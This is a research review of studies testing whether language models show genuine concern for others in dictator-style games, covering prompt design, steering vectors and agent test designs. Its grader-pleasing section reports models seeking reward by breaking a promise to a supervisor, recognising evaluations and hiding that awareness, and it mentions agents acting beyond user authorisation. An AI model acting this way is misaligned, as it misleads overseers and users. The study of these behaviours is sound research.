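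But the adviser prompt changed more than the role. It ended with a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, while neither of the other prompts stated an aim. A model that simply follows instructions would recommend giving zero when the player wants points, and might default to an even split when the prompt states no aim. To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers would have to remove the reminder from the adviser prompt or add it to the player prompt.

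Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B, at the bottom of the table, recommended giving away about half the pot even when reminded to consider only Player A's points. Giving nothing would have earned Player A the most. The models' offers of half when they played the game themselves are therefore weak evidence of regard for Player B.

Personas mattered much less than these prompts for most models. Cook and colleagues gave seven of the models 60 different personas and found that the persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the others. Gemma 3 also began offering some money when given a persona.

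### A recipient who can still refuse

The recipient in this experiment could accept or reject the offer. If the recipient rejected it, the dictator kept the whole pot, so rejection could never hurt the dictator, and a selfish one should still have offered nothing. The payoffs are those of a dictator game in which the recipient can refuse a gift, but the wording is much closer to the ultimatum game, and some of the models' explanations fit that game better.

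Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 described its low offers as a bet that the recipient would take something rather than nothing, even though it could only lose money if the recipient accepted. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, noted that it would keep everything if its offer was rejected, but defended an offer of 45% partly because it gave both sides an incentive to accept. If we take these explanations at face value, the models made their offers to win acceptance, so the offers would not measure non-reciprocal concern.

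A second game in the same study helps check whether the models responded to the rules. The dictator divided the pot into two shares, and the recipient chose which one to take. A selfish dictator should divide the pot evenly in this game, and nearly all the models' offers were close to half. Gemma 3 offered about half when an even split was in its interest and nothing when it was not, so its choices followed the payoffs even if its explanation did not. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered about half in both games. Their offers may reflect a preference for equality or a habit of answering "half" to any question about dividing money, and these two games cannot distinguish between those explanations.

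### The game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also tried prompt masking, rewording a game so that its payoffs stay the same but a model is less likely to recognise it. In one version, a trader holds a large position in foreign currency and can offer an institutional buyer a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount. After reading the models' written reasoning, the researchers concluded that masking works at least partly by leading models away from what they know about published experiments.

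The disguise also makes the recipient a financial institution, with no apparent need and no claim to a discount. Someone who shares a windfall with a fellow student would probably not sell currency to a bank at half price, but that would not show that she shared the windfall only because she recognised the dictator game. The model also becomes an adviser rather than a player, because the prompt asks what a trader, whose business is making money, should choose. Three of the models that offered about half as players had already recommended offering almost nothing when asked for advice without the disguise.

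Other disguises had less consistent effects. In one, the user has brought some yen home from Japan and could sell them at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance. When the models were not asked to explain their answers, the estimated discount for the acquaintance was zero for Gemma 3, 13% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, 16% for Phi 4 Reasoning, 39% for OLMo 2 and 53% for Phi 4. Phi 4 was as generous with the user's yen as it had been with Player A's pot. Asking for an explanation cut OLMo 2's discount to about 17%.

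None of these five models offered a noticeably larger discount to the best friend than to the acquaintance. A person who cared about the buyer or followed ordinary norms of friendship would probably favor the friend. Seven of Ma's models gave more to friends, but Ma told the models outright that the game was between friends, strangers or strangers who would meet, while the yen story mentions the friend in passing.

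Gemma 3 became more generous in one disguise, a story about a landlord who may lower a tenant's rent. It gave nothing in the original game, but its answers to two versions of this story implied a reduction of about 12% or 13%. If masking only removed learned generosity, it should not have made the model more generous. A better explanation is that what counts as a reasonable amount depends on the story, whether it involves a rent reduction or a discount to a bank.

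To find out how much recognition matters, researchers would need to change only the familiar vocabulary of players, pots and offers, and keep a recipient who is a person and would benefit from the money. They could also keep that vocabulary and make the recipient a bank. Cook and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the recipient together, and they say they did not try to separate the models' knowledge from their preferences.

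### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula to the undisguised offers. They concluded that every model they could fit, except Llama 4 Maverick, was notably more averse to inequality than people are. Gemma 3 always gave the same answer, so they could not estimate the formula's weights for it.

Cook and colleagues compared the models' dislike of being ahead with the wrong human figure, 0.42, which measures people's dislike of being behind. Fehr and Schmidt use α for the weight on being behind and β for the weight on being ahead. Cook and colleagues swapped the two letters in their own formula but took their human values from a study that uses the original notation.

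That study is Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. The average weight was 0.426 on being behind and 0.290 on being ahead. A larger version from later that year, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, found averages of 0.467 and 0.331. The weight on being ahead is the relevant one for a dictator who starts with all the money.

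Correcting the benchmark widens the gap between the models and people. After conversion from logarithms, the models' weights on being ahead range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Maverick's, which is 0.17. Most are at least five times the human average.

Weights this large are hard to take literally. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that anyone with a weight above 1 would destroy her own money to reduce her lead. With a weight of 3.7, holding $10 while the other player has nothing scores 10 − 37 = −27, so destroying the $10 would raise the score to 0. Cook and colleagues never gave the models the option of destroying money.

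In the games that were run, every weight above 0.5 leads to the same best choice, an even split. Above that point, the size of the estimate depends largely on how the replies scatter around half. Repeated replies from one model tend to be alike, so OLMo 2's weight of 3.7 mostly reflects how regularly it answers "half" and doesn't show that it dislikes inequality many times as strongly as a person does.

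### What models know about human dictators

Models learn from text that includes decades of research on these games. Cook and colleagues found references to that research in the models' explanations, and they cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which more advanced models often recognised a game and recalled the strategy that theory recommends. Recognising the game could raise or lower a model's offer, because the model could repeat what people usually do, give the textbook answer of zero, or choose whatever readers of the research would call fair.

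Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, tested this knowledge directly. They collected the instructions for 108 dictator games that researchers had run with people in 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4 and asked how 1,000 people in the country where the game was run would choose. They also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, which often misunderstood the task.

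In the 94 standard games, people gave an average of 30.6%, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of them. For 41 games, the researchers could also compare the full range of choices.

| Choice | Share of people | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly placed the three peaks but predicted that more than twice as many people would give everything as actually did. The journal version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (2025), added GPT-4o, which also underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism.

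Eight of the games let the dictator take money. GPT-4 predicted that 55.5% of people would give something in these games, compared with 77.4% in the standard ones. This drop matches the direction of List's result, but GPT-4 greatly overestimated how much people would give, predicting an average gift of 17.6% when the real dictators took an average of 16.7%.

This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the models that transferred less when they could take. If GPT-4 could predict that people give less often when they can take, a similar model could reproduce the effect by doing what it predicts people would do. Even if a model gave in a smaller share of games when it could take, that would not show whether it has preferences or norms of its own.

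GPT-4 does not seem to have reproduced the results of particular studies. Capraro and colleagues found the same pattern using only studies that appeared online before 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Neither a study's publication date nor its number of citations significantly affected the accuracy of the prediction. If GPT-4 had memorised individual results, it should have done better on older and more famous experiments. Its predictions more likely combined general information about the research with an overestimate of how generous people are.

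Six other games tested whether GPT-4 could predict how wording affects generosity. In each, the dictator could transfer everything or nothing. The payoffs stayed the same, but the instructions used a different verb for the choice. Only 5% of people were generous when this meant choosing to "boost" the other player, compared with 29% when it meant choosing not to "steal". GPT-4 predicted 37% and 55%. It correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity, but not that "boost" would produce so little.

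Researchers disagree about whether to hide an experiment's design from a model. According to Cook and colleagues, Gui and Toubia argued in 2023 that models respond less consistently when they aren't told what the experimenter is varying, and that researchers should tell them. Telling a model that other participants can take money makes it less likely to misread its own version of the game, but also gives it a strong clue about what the researcher is testing, which is likely to produce experimenter demand effects.

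### Answers that sound good

Capraro and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's optimism about people comes partly from training on human ratings, though they could not test this. Raters may prefer answers that sound kind or fair, so a model trained on their ratings may produce such answers both when it predicts a person's gift and when it chooses its own. Cook and colleagues raise the same concern about the even splits in their experiment. They cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which GPT-4 described its personality as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was judging its answers.

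This resembles the effect of an audience on a human dictator, but it is harder to remove. A double-blind procedure can hide a person's choice from the experimenter, but the experimenter has to read a model's reply to record it. The experimenter can promise secrecy in the prompt, but if the reply then changes, the change may only reflect the model's prediction of how people behave in secret.

Pleasing the user is a narrower explanation, which the three prompts roughly test. If it is right, offers should be highest when the user is the recipient. Llama 4 Maverick fit that prediction, offering the user 20% and an imaginary Player B only 2%. The two Mistral Small models did the opposite, offering the user 16% and 29%, compared with 44% and 51% for Player B. The prompts differ in other ways, since only the Player B prompt calls the situation a bargaining game. But flattering the recipient can't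 explain the Mistral models' generosity, while a tendency to give answers any reader would find fair still could.

The words in a model's explanation don't establish whether it gives out of concern for the recipient. Ma counted words that psychologists associate with compassion and empathy. Words such as "our", "friends" and "family" accompanied larger transfers in nine of the ten main models, but most other categories had no consistent link to transfer size. Ma also warns that models may produce plausible reasons after the fact.

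Emotional prompts have a similar weakness. Some experiments have found that sadness makes people share more, and *Sparks of Rationality* reports that telling Qwen3-4B to feel sad reliably raised its gifts as dictator. But such prompts often had extreme effects. When told to feel even mild fear, the same model refused every gamble, however favorable. The paper illustrates this with reasoning in which the model works out that a gamble is worth taking, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. If the sadness prompt works the same way, the model gives more because a sad person is supposed to, possibly without considering the recipient's welfare.

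## Changing giving from inside the model

A model's reply can't show why it gave $50, because many different computations could produce that number. Researchers can examine the computation itself in open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They can also try to change the model's output by altering its internal activations while it runs, which is called steering, and see whether the gift changes.

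### Activations, features and steering vectors

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) explains the process using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model splits the prompt into words and parts of words and turns each into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each list passes through 32 layers, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers at any layer are the model's activations. Layers mostly add to the list instead of replacing it, so much of what a researcher inserts at one layer remains at the end.

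A single number in the list means little, since it helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + … + a constant

For any text, nearly all the strengths are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Researchers work out what a feature represents by checking which texts activate it or which words it makes more likely. For example, one feature in Llama raises the probability of the words "split" and "50", and another raises the probability of "zero".

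Activation patching tests whether features affect an answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that calls the model generous and one that calls it selfish, and records the activations. She then runs the generous prompt again, but overwrites the features being tested with their values from the selfish run. If the gift falls, those features helped cause the difference in giving between the two prompts.

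A steering vector is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to the model's activations without changing the prompt. It is usually the difference between two sets of average activations. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) under generous prompts and (1, 2) under selfish ones. The vector would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to neutral activations of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), and subtracting half gives (1, 2.5).

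### Finding the features behind a gift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked the model how much of $100 to give another player and calculated the average gift from the probabilities of its ten most likely answers. With a neutral prompt, the average was 46.4%. Calling the model "a generous decision maker" raised it to 49.1%, and changing "generous" to "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The model gave almost as much with the neutral prompt as with the generous one, so the difference between the generous and selfish prompts mostly reflects the effect of telling the model to be selfish.

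The researchers then looked for features that accounted for the difference in activations. They repeated the comparison with eight variations, such as a different sum or "egoistic" instead of "selfish", and kept only features that differed in the same direction every time. They selected the 2,048 of these with the largest contributions, about one in every 4,100 features in the model.

They also sorted some of the features into those more active on tasks that call for deliberate reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and those more active on tasks that call for quick judgements, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The table shows what happened when they gave features their "selfish" values while the prompt still described the model as generous.

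| Features overwritten | Average gift |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% |
| Both groups together (655) | 30.3% |
| Deliberate reasoning (328) | 38.8% |
| Quick judgement (327) | 48.1% |
| Random selection of the remaining features (327) | 48.6% |

Overwriting all the selected features closed about two-thirds of the gap between the generous and selfish prompts. Overwriting a random selection of features had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. Overwriting the deliberate-reasoning group cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, while overwriting the quick-judgement group cut it by only 1.0. Overwriting both cut it by 18.8 points, far more than the two separate effects combined, so the quick-judgement features matter more when the deliberate-reasoning features also change.

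The label "deliberate reasoning" may also be misleading. The model answered with a single number and wrote no reasoning. Mathematics problems involve more numbers than film reviews do, so some features in the deliberate group may simply help produce numerical answers. Zhang and colleagues treat the labels as descriptions of which benchmarks activate a feature, not as evidence of human-like thinking.

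The researchers also used word lists to pick out features that favour words about dividing money, such as "half" or "nothing", and features that favour emotional words, such as "guilt" or "love". Overwriting the money features changed gifts substantially, but overwriting the emotion features had almost no effect. The features that affected giving were therefore closely related to the answer the model had to give. This result isn't evidence of concern for the recipient, but it doesn't rule it out, since a feature could represent another player's welfare without favouring any word on the lists.

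### The same vector in other games

Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between the generous and selfish states and added it under neutral prompts. In the dictator game, adding the vector moved answers towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards giving nothing. They then applied the same vector to other games.

In the trust game, one player decides how much of $100 to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player may return some. Llama sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector also had broadly consistent effects on ultimatum offers, contributions to a shared fund, and dictator games in which each dollar passed was worth 25 cents or $4 to the recipient. It barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, such as working out the price of a ball from the combined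 price of a bat and ball.

These results are good evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model just matches the word "generous" in one prompt with a number like 50. The prompts for the other games contained neither "generous" nor "selfish", yet the same internal change affected them all. The puzzles also show that the vector doesn't just make every number larger.

However, the puzzles had one correct answer and no money to divide. The games all had nearly the same wording, and in each the model gave a whole number *x* to send, offer or contribute instead of keeping. The vector could therefore represent a willingness to part with money, whoever benefits. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on two tasks with no other player. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other, between today and next year. They describe the results as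 consistent with evidence that people's preferences in different areas are correlated, which suggests that the vector affected these choices too and so isn't specific to other people's welfare.

The size of the trust-game effect raises a similar doubt. Sending $25 would give both players $75 if the second player returned nothing. Sending $43 leaves the first player with $57 and gives the second about $129. A preference for equal payoffs would not lead a model to send that much unless it predicted that some of the money would be returned, but a bias towards the answer "half" might.

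### Vectors from moral dilemmas and currency trades

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoided some of this dependence on similar wording by deriving its vector from ordinary moral dilemmas. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 questions about matters such as volunteering and helping colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each one under instructions to emphasise either helping others or self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for altruism, and the researchers kept the pairs whose ratings differed clearly. They then averaged the difference in activations across these pairs to get a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait.

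Adding three times this vector raised Qwen's average dictator gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Subtracting it reduced gifts slightly at first, but stronger subtraction made them rise again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single direction inside the model.

The two models also differed in how much they gave by default. Llama's neutral gift was close to its generous one, which left plenty of room to reduce it. Qwen gave little by default, and its activations without any instruction resembled those under instructions to be self-interested, so it had more room for an increase. This could explain why suppression was weak in Qwen, but not why strong suppression increased giving. At high strengths, Qwen's replies became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so some of the odd gifts may have occurred because the model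 was no longer working properly.

Steering also changed what Qwen wrote more than what it did. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could offer compensation, adding five times the vector tripled the altruism rating of its replies but raised the compensation by only half. When steered with a similar vector for forgiveness, the model wrote warmly about rebuilding trust with a partner who had kept everything, but sent that partner less money. Judging the vector by the tone of the replies would have overestimated its effect on behaviour.

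Sun and Zhang made another vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. This vector changed the model's predictions of the other player's gifts more than the original vector did. Part of the original vector's effect is therefore specific to the character the model is playing, rather than the result of portraying everyone as kind.

Cook and colleagues took their vectors from an even less similar setting, their version of the game disguised as currency trading. They contrasted prompts for "a rationally optimizing agent" with prompts for "a fair and equitable agent", then applied the resulting control vectors to Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 in the undisguised dictator game. Pushing towards optimisation tended to move offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, moved towards equal offers only at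 extreme strengths.

The effect carried over from currency trading to a dictator game, so it is harder to attribute to the vocabulary of either task. The transfer doesn't show that steering can change every preference, though. When Cook and colleagues tried to change the models' patience in a job-search task, control vectors worked well in Phi 4 but had no effect in Gemma 3.

Ma's experiment shows why researchers should check whether stronger steering has a larger effect. Ma derived a vector from the difference between male and female personas in Llama 3.1 8B and injected the part that pointed towards giving. Ma ran 1,000 games for each of 1,891 combinations of layer and strength. In 320 combinations, the female persona had a statistically significant effect on whether the model transferred money, and the effect was positive in 315 of them. But the effect was unrelated to the strength of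 the injection, and was often positive even when the injection should have reduced it.

Those 320 results may have little to do with steering. Without any injection, Ma had estimated a small positive effect of the female persona that was not statistically significant. If that estimate was correct and the injections did nothing, about a fifth of the combinations would still have produced a significant result, almost always a positive one. Ma found significant results in 17% of them.

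The choice of game matters as well. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, found that steering Llama 3.3 70B often outperformed a simple persona prompt, though the advantage shrank when they gave the model worked examples. They tested altruism by checking whether the model accepted low ultimatum offers. Someone who cares about the proposer should accept them, and so should someone who cares only about money, so a change in acceptance can't show which motive the steering strengthened.

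### A generous role or concern for the recipient

All three vectors that changed dictator gifts came from telling a model what kind of character to be. They may represent how such a character talks and divides money without representing how the recipient fares. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that steering vectors work mainly by amplifying features a model already has. Any model trained on human writing must have some representation of generous people, since it can write about them, but having that representation doesn't mean the model cares about anyone.

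The distinction is complicated because a model's usual assistant character is also a persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats as an open question how far a persona's behaviour depends on internal states that work like beliefs and desires. A persona could in principle include something like a desire for the recipient to do well. The useful test is therefore whether the recipient's welfare affects the model's choice, and whether it still does when the persona changes.

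A first experiment could test the existing vectors in two versions of the game. In one, each dollar the model passes adds a dollar to the recipient's payment. In the other, the organiser also deducts two dollars from the recipient's fee for every dollar passed, so each transfer leaves the recipient worse off by the amount passed. Researchers must first check that the model understands this. If a vector only makes the model behave like someone who hands over money, it should raise transfers in both versions. If it makes the model act for the recipient's benefit, it should raise transfers in the first version and lower them in the second.

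Passing that test would not be enough, because a model playing a generous character well would also avoid harmful gifts. The decisive experiment would look for features without using any words about character. The researcher would keep the model's instructions identical and change only how the recipient fares, for example whether the money would prevent an eviction or make no difference. She would repeat this across many stories and keep the features that consistently track the recipient's welfare, but would have to exclude any that respond to bad outcomes in general or to harm to the model itself. *The Pain Axis* (2026) makes the opposite distinction, looking for a representation of pain happening to the model and excluding harm to someone else.

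She would then patch these features while the model played the dictator game. Suppose a model with neutral instructions gives $60 to a recipient facing eviction and $20 to one who is comfortable. If replacing the features from the first case with those from the second brings the gift close to $20, the model's representation of the recipient's welfare helped cause the larger gift. Next, she would repeat the test with the model as an accountant, a trader and a selfish player. If the recipient's welfare matters only when the prompt or a steering vector supplies a generous character, the role better explains the giving. If it still matters in roles that give no reason for generosity, and at least weakly in the selfish one, the case for something like concern is much stronger.

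Behavioural evidence suggests that giving depends on both the giver's role and the recipient. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often Claude gave to another AI model, either GPT-5.5 or a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, in a simulated software-development setting. The role described in the system prompt set the range within which giving varied, and the identity of the other model accounted for the remaining variation. Giving varied most when the prompt contained little about Claude's role. A test of concern for the recipient should therefore include a condition with almost no role description, since a detailed role could hide any effect the recipient has.

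## Designing a test of non-reciprocal concern for language-model agents

A person who gives away $3 of her $10 goes home with $3 less, which is why her gift can be evidence of concern. A language model that answers "3" doesn't obviously lose anything. To learn about concern from its answer, a tester first has to give the model something to lose, a recipient it has reason to think is real, and resources it is entitled to give away.

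### What the human game takes for granted

Human dictators can spend the money they keep. Cook and colleagues hold that language models don't want anything, although training gives them tendencies that resemble preferences. Under the altruism formula, a dictator who puts weight *v* on her own money and *w* on the recipient's gives away w/(v + w) of the total, so a person with v = 0.8 and w = 0.2 gives 20%. If a model has no use for money, *v* is zero, and it should give everything away for any *w* above zero. We then couldn't use its giving rate to measure the strength of its concern. Most models split the money evenly instead, which looks more like following a rule about dividing things than balancing two interests.

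The best reply is that a goal can give an agent a use for resources. An agent with a task and a limited budget needs the budget for the task, so helping someone else means leaving some of its own work undone. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested whether this tradeoff affects helping. They gave pairs of agents separate coding tasks and scored each agent only on its own results. One agent's tasks depended on changes the other could make, but never the reverse, so the helper could not expect a favour in return.

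Helpers running on GPT-6-Luna made the needed change in 86% of tasks when they had 15 turns per task, in 43% when they had eight, and in none when they had four. With four turns, they still succeeded at 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers told the helpers to assist when possible, they did so in 87% of tasks with the same four turns, so the short budget had not made helping impossible.

So a goal can compete with helping, at least in this model. But with 15 turns, the helpers also succeeded at all their own tasks, so they gave up little or nothing they were working for by helping. A better test would measure help that clearly lowers the agent's own score.

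It is harder to say who loses when a model gives. A person who gives money away has less afterwards, whereas a model normally starts its next conversation afresh. One answer is that giving can be informative even if the loss doesn't last. Someone who leaves her savings to a stranger in her will won't live to miss them, but she has still passed up other uses for them. Similarly, an agent that leaves part of its task unfinished to help someone has passed up something it was pursuing, so the help is evidence about its priorities whether or not it can suffer a loss.

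The human game also assumes that dictators believe the recipient is real. Models have learned from many descriptions of games with imaginary players, and a prompt about "Player B" gives them no reason to think this player is real. A tester can use a real recipient and let the agent verify that she exists. An agent with tools could open the recipient's files, see her work stall for lack of funds and watch it resume after a transfer.

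The tester can also run a separate version of the test in which the agent is told that the recipient is fictional. If the agent gives just as much, either it assumed both recipients were fictional or it gave for some reason other than what would happen to the recipient.

### Giving away someone else's money

An agent that books travel or orders supplies has no money of its own, so if it gives a stranger $20, the money comes from its user. An agent that refuses to give may be loyal to the user rather than indifferent to the stranger. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, offered much less as an adviser than as a player.

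In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked what people consider appropriate when a model decides for someone. Using Krupka and Weber's method, they had 1,153 British adults rate 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model.

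Both groups gave the even split the highest average rating. But people rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when a model had chosen them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.20 for the even split, 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.10 for giving nothing. Ratings did not differ significantly for gifts of £8 or more. Nearly twice as many people considered giving away the full £10 most appropriate when a model was deciding.

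These differences are modest, since neighbouring answers on the rating scale are 0.67 apart. People rated the model lower even for an equal split, so some may have disliked the idea of delegating the decision. But in a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, people found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an ultimatum offer on someone's behalf as for the person to reject it.

The raters were onlookers with none of their own money at stake. A user who discovers that her agent has given half her money to a stranger may judge it more harshly, and the study included no raters in that position. Developers therefore can't use the ratings to decide how generous an agent should be with its user's money.

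Users' instructions often leave this open too. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish when a user's stated preferences settle what to do from when they don't. An agent may therefore do something the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted. It could give money away because it assumed the user would want to share, without any concern for the recipient.

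A tester can reduce this problem by having the user give the agent a fixed allowance, which it may spend on its assigned task or on someone else's. This permission is a hint to consider helping, so every version of the test has to use the same wording. The task still belongs to the user, so the test can show how an agent weighs a stranger's needs against its job, but not what it would do with its own money.

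### Pleasing the grader

Companies train language models partly by having people or programs grade their answers, and a model may learn to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. A model's gift in a dictator game could therefore be strategic, even though Einwiller and colleagues describe a dictator's gift as "purely non-strategic". This is the counterpart of experimenter demand, and it could be stronger in models than in people because graders shape a model's behaviour throughout much of its training, while a student meets the experimenter for only an hour.

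A model's help can still be sincere if the model was trained by grading. Graders may have rewarded kindness until the model became disposed to help people, much as evolution may have produced real concern because concern aided survival and reproduction. A test should therefore check whether the model's behaviour now depends on its beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

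A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and manuals about a world in which graders prefer one thing and users or company leaders prefer the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. For any behaviour X, they then calculated

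gap = (share doing X when only the grader wants X) − (share doing X when only the other party wants X)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's wishes over the user's. The documents have to describe what both want, because a model that learns only that graders like X may infer that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and company leaders want honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A model like the late version might be generous in a test only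 because it believed that graders reward generosity.

The method resembles the two-way hints that de Quidt and colleagues gave people, but the model gets its belief from training instead of from the prompt. Højmark and colleagues chose training partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their selected example transcripts, the model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and users as a test and writes code in the style that users prefer. Adding "nobody is evaluating this" to a prompt may therefore make the model think about evaluation.

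Models do not always reveal that they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and others titled "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated." They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. An explanation that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

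Models trained on fictional documents sometimes fail to recall the planted belief in complicated tasks, so a gap of zero may only mean that the documents had no effect. The training could also change a model in unintended ways, and future models may detect that someone has altered their beliefs. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

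### Do choices in games predict what agents do?

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's gifts in dictator games predict what it does in longer tasks. Two studies from 2026 address related questions.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared one-off choices with behaviour in games of one to five rounds. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 sets of choices about money and the environment, including decisions like those that Andreoni and Miller gave students. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. The researchers used the choices in each setting to estimate how much weight a model put on the partner's payoff. All three models weighted it about as much as their own in the one-off choices but gave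 it almost no weight in the games.

One of the games shows why this difference matters. Each token a player contributes returns less than one token to her, but the two players together gain more than one. Suppose she gets back 0.4 and her partner gets 0.8. A player who weights both payoffs equally values the contribution at ½ × (0.4 − 1) + ½ × 0.8 = 0.1, so she contributes everything. A player who counts only her own payoff would lose 0.6 on each token, so she contributes nothing. In the last round, when no one could respond anymore, Muse and Qwen earned a lot and left their partners with little, although their one-off choices had predicted a more balanced outcome.

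The games could detect concern for the partner. The estimated weight on the partner's payoff averaged 0.93 when the researchers told the models to value only that payoff, and 0.05 when they told the models to value only their own. The models could therefore act on a concern that the prompt assigned to them, but the concern they seemed to show in one-off choices did not carry over to the games by default. Behaviour in one game did help predict behaviour in the others, which suggests that a test should resemble the setting it is meant to predict.

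All of this took place in described games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) also studied models doing longer work with real tools. They had 41 open-weight models play six cooperation games, none of them a dictator game. Teams of agents running on the same models then analysed data and wrote scientific reports, with all teams drawing on one budget.

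Models that took more from a shared pool in one game later wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after the researchers allowed for general ability. Other links were mixed. In a game where everyone's payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, models that made more effort wrote more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality. The gain in accuracy was small, at about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of effort.

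So choices in games can provide some information about how models behave in longer tasks. But the agents in these teams were working towards a common result, and a model that is good at teamwork may not help an outsider who can give nothing back.

Asking a model how it behaves is easier than testing its behaviour, but less reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements written for language models, about habits such as flattering agreement and needless refusal. The models described themselves consistently, but verbosity was the only trait on which their descriptions matched their behaviour.

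### A worked design

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent is checking 60 invoices for a company. Each check uses two credits of computing time, and the agent has 100 credits, enough to check 50. Its score is the number of invoices it checks. On the same system, a deaf student is captioning 20 recorded lectures, also at two credits each, but has only enough credits for 10. The company has told the agent that it may transfer credits to other users and that the company will accept whatever it decides.

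If the agent transfers 20 credits, the student can caption all her lectures and the agent checks 40 invoices instead of 50. The student and her lectures are real, and the agent can look at her captioning job before deciding.

In the baseline, the student leaves the system when her job ends, the prompt does not mention monitoring, and the agent can either transfer the credits or do nothing. The tester then changes one feature at a time. In one version, the student will later control credits that the agent needs for its next batch of invoices. In another, the agent sees a notice that a reviewer reads all transfers. In a third, the agent may also take the student's 20 credits, which would let it check all 60 invoices and leave her with no captions.

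The table shows how often an agent might transfer the credits if it had only one motive.

| Motive | Baseline | Student can repay | Reviewer reads transfers | Taking is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the student | 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| A norm of sharing | 60% | 62% | 66% | 25% |
| Hope of repayment | 8% | 65% | 9% | 7% |
| Pleasing a reviewer | 10% | 12% | 70% | 12% |

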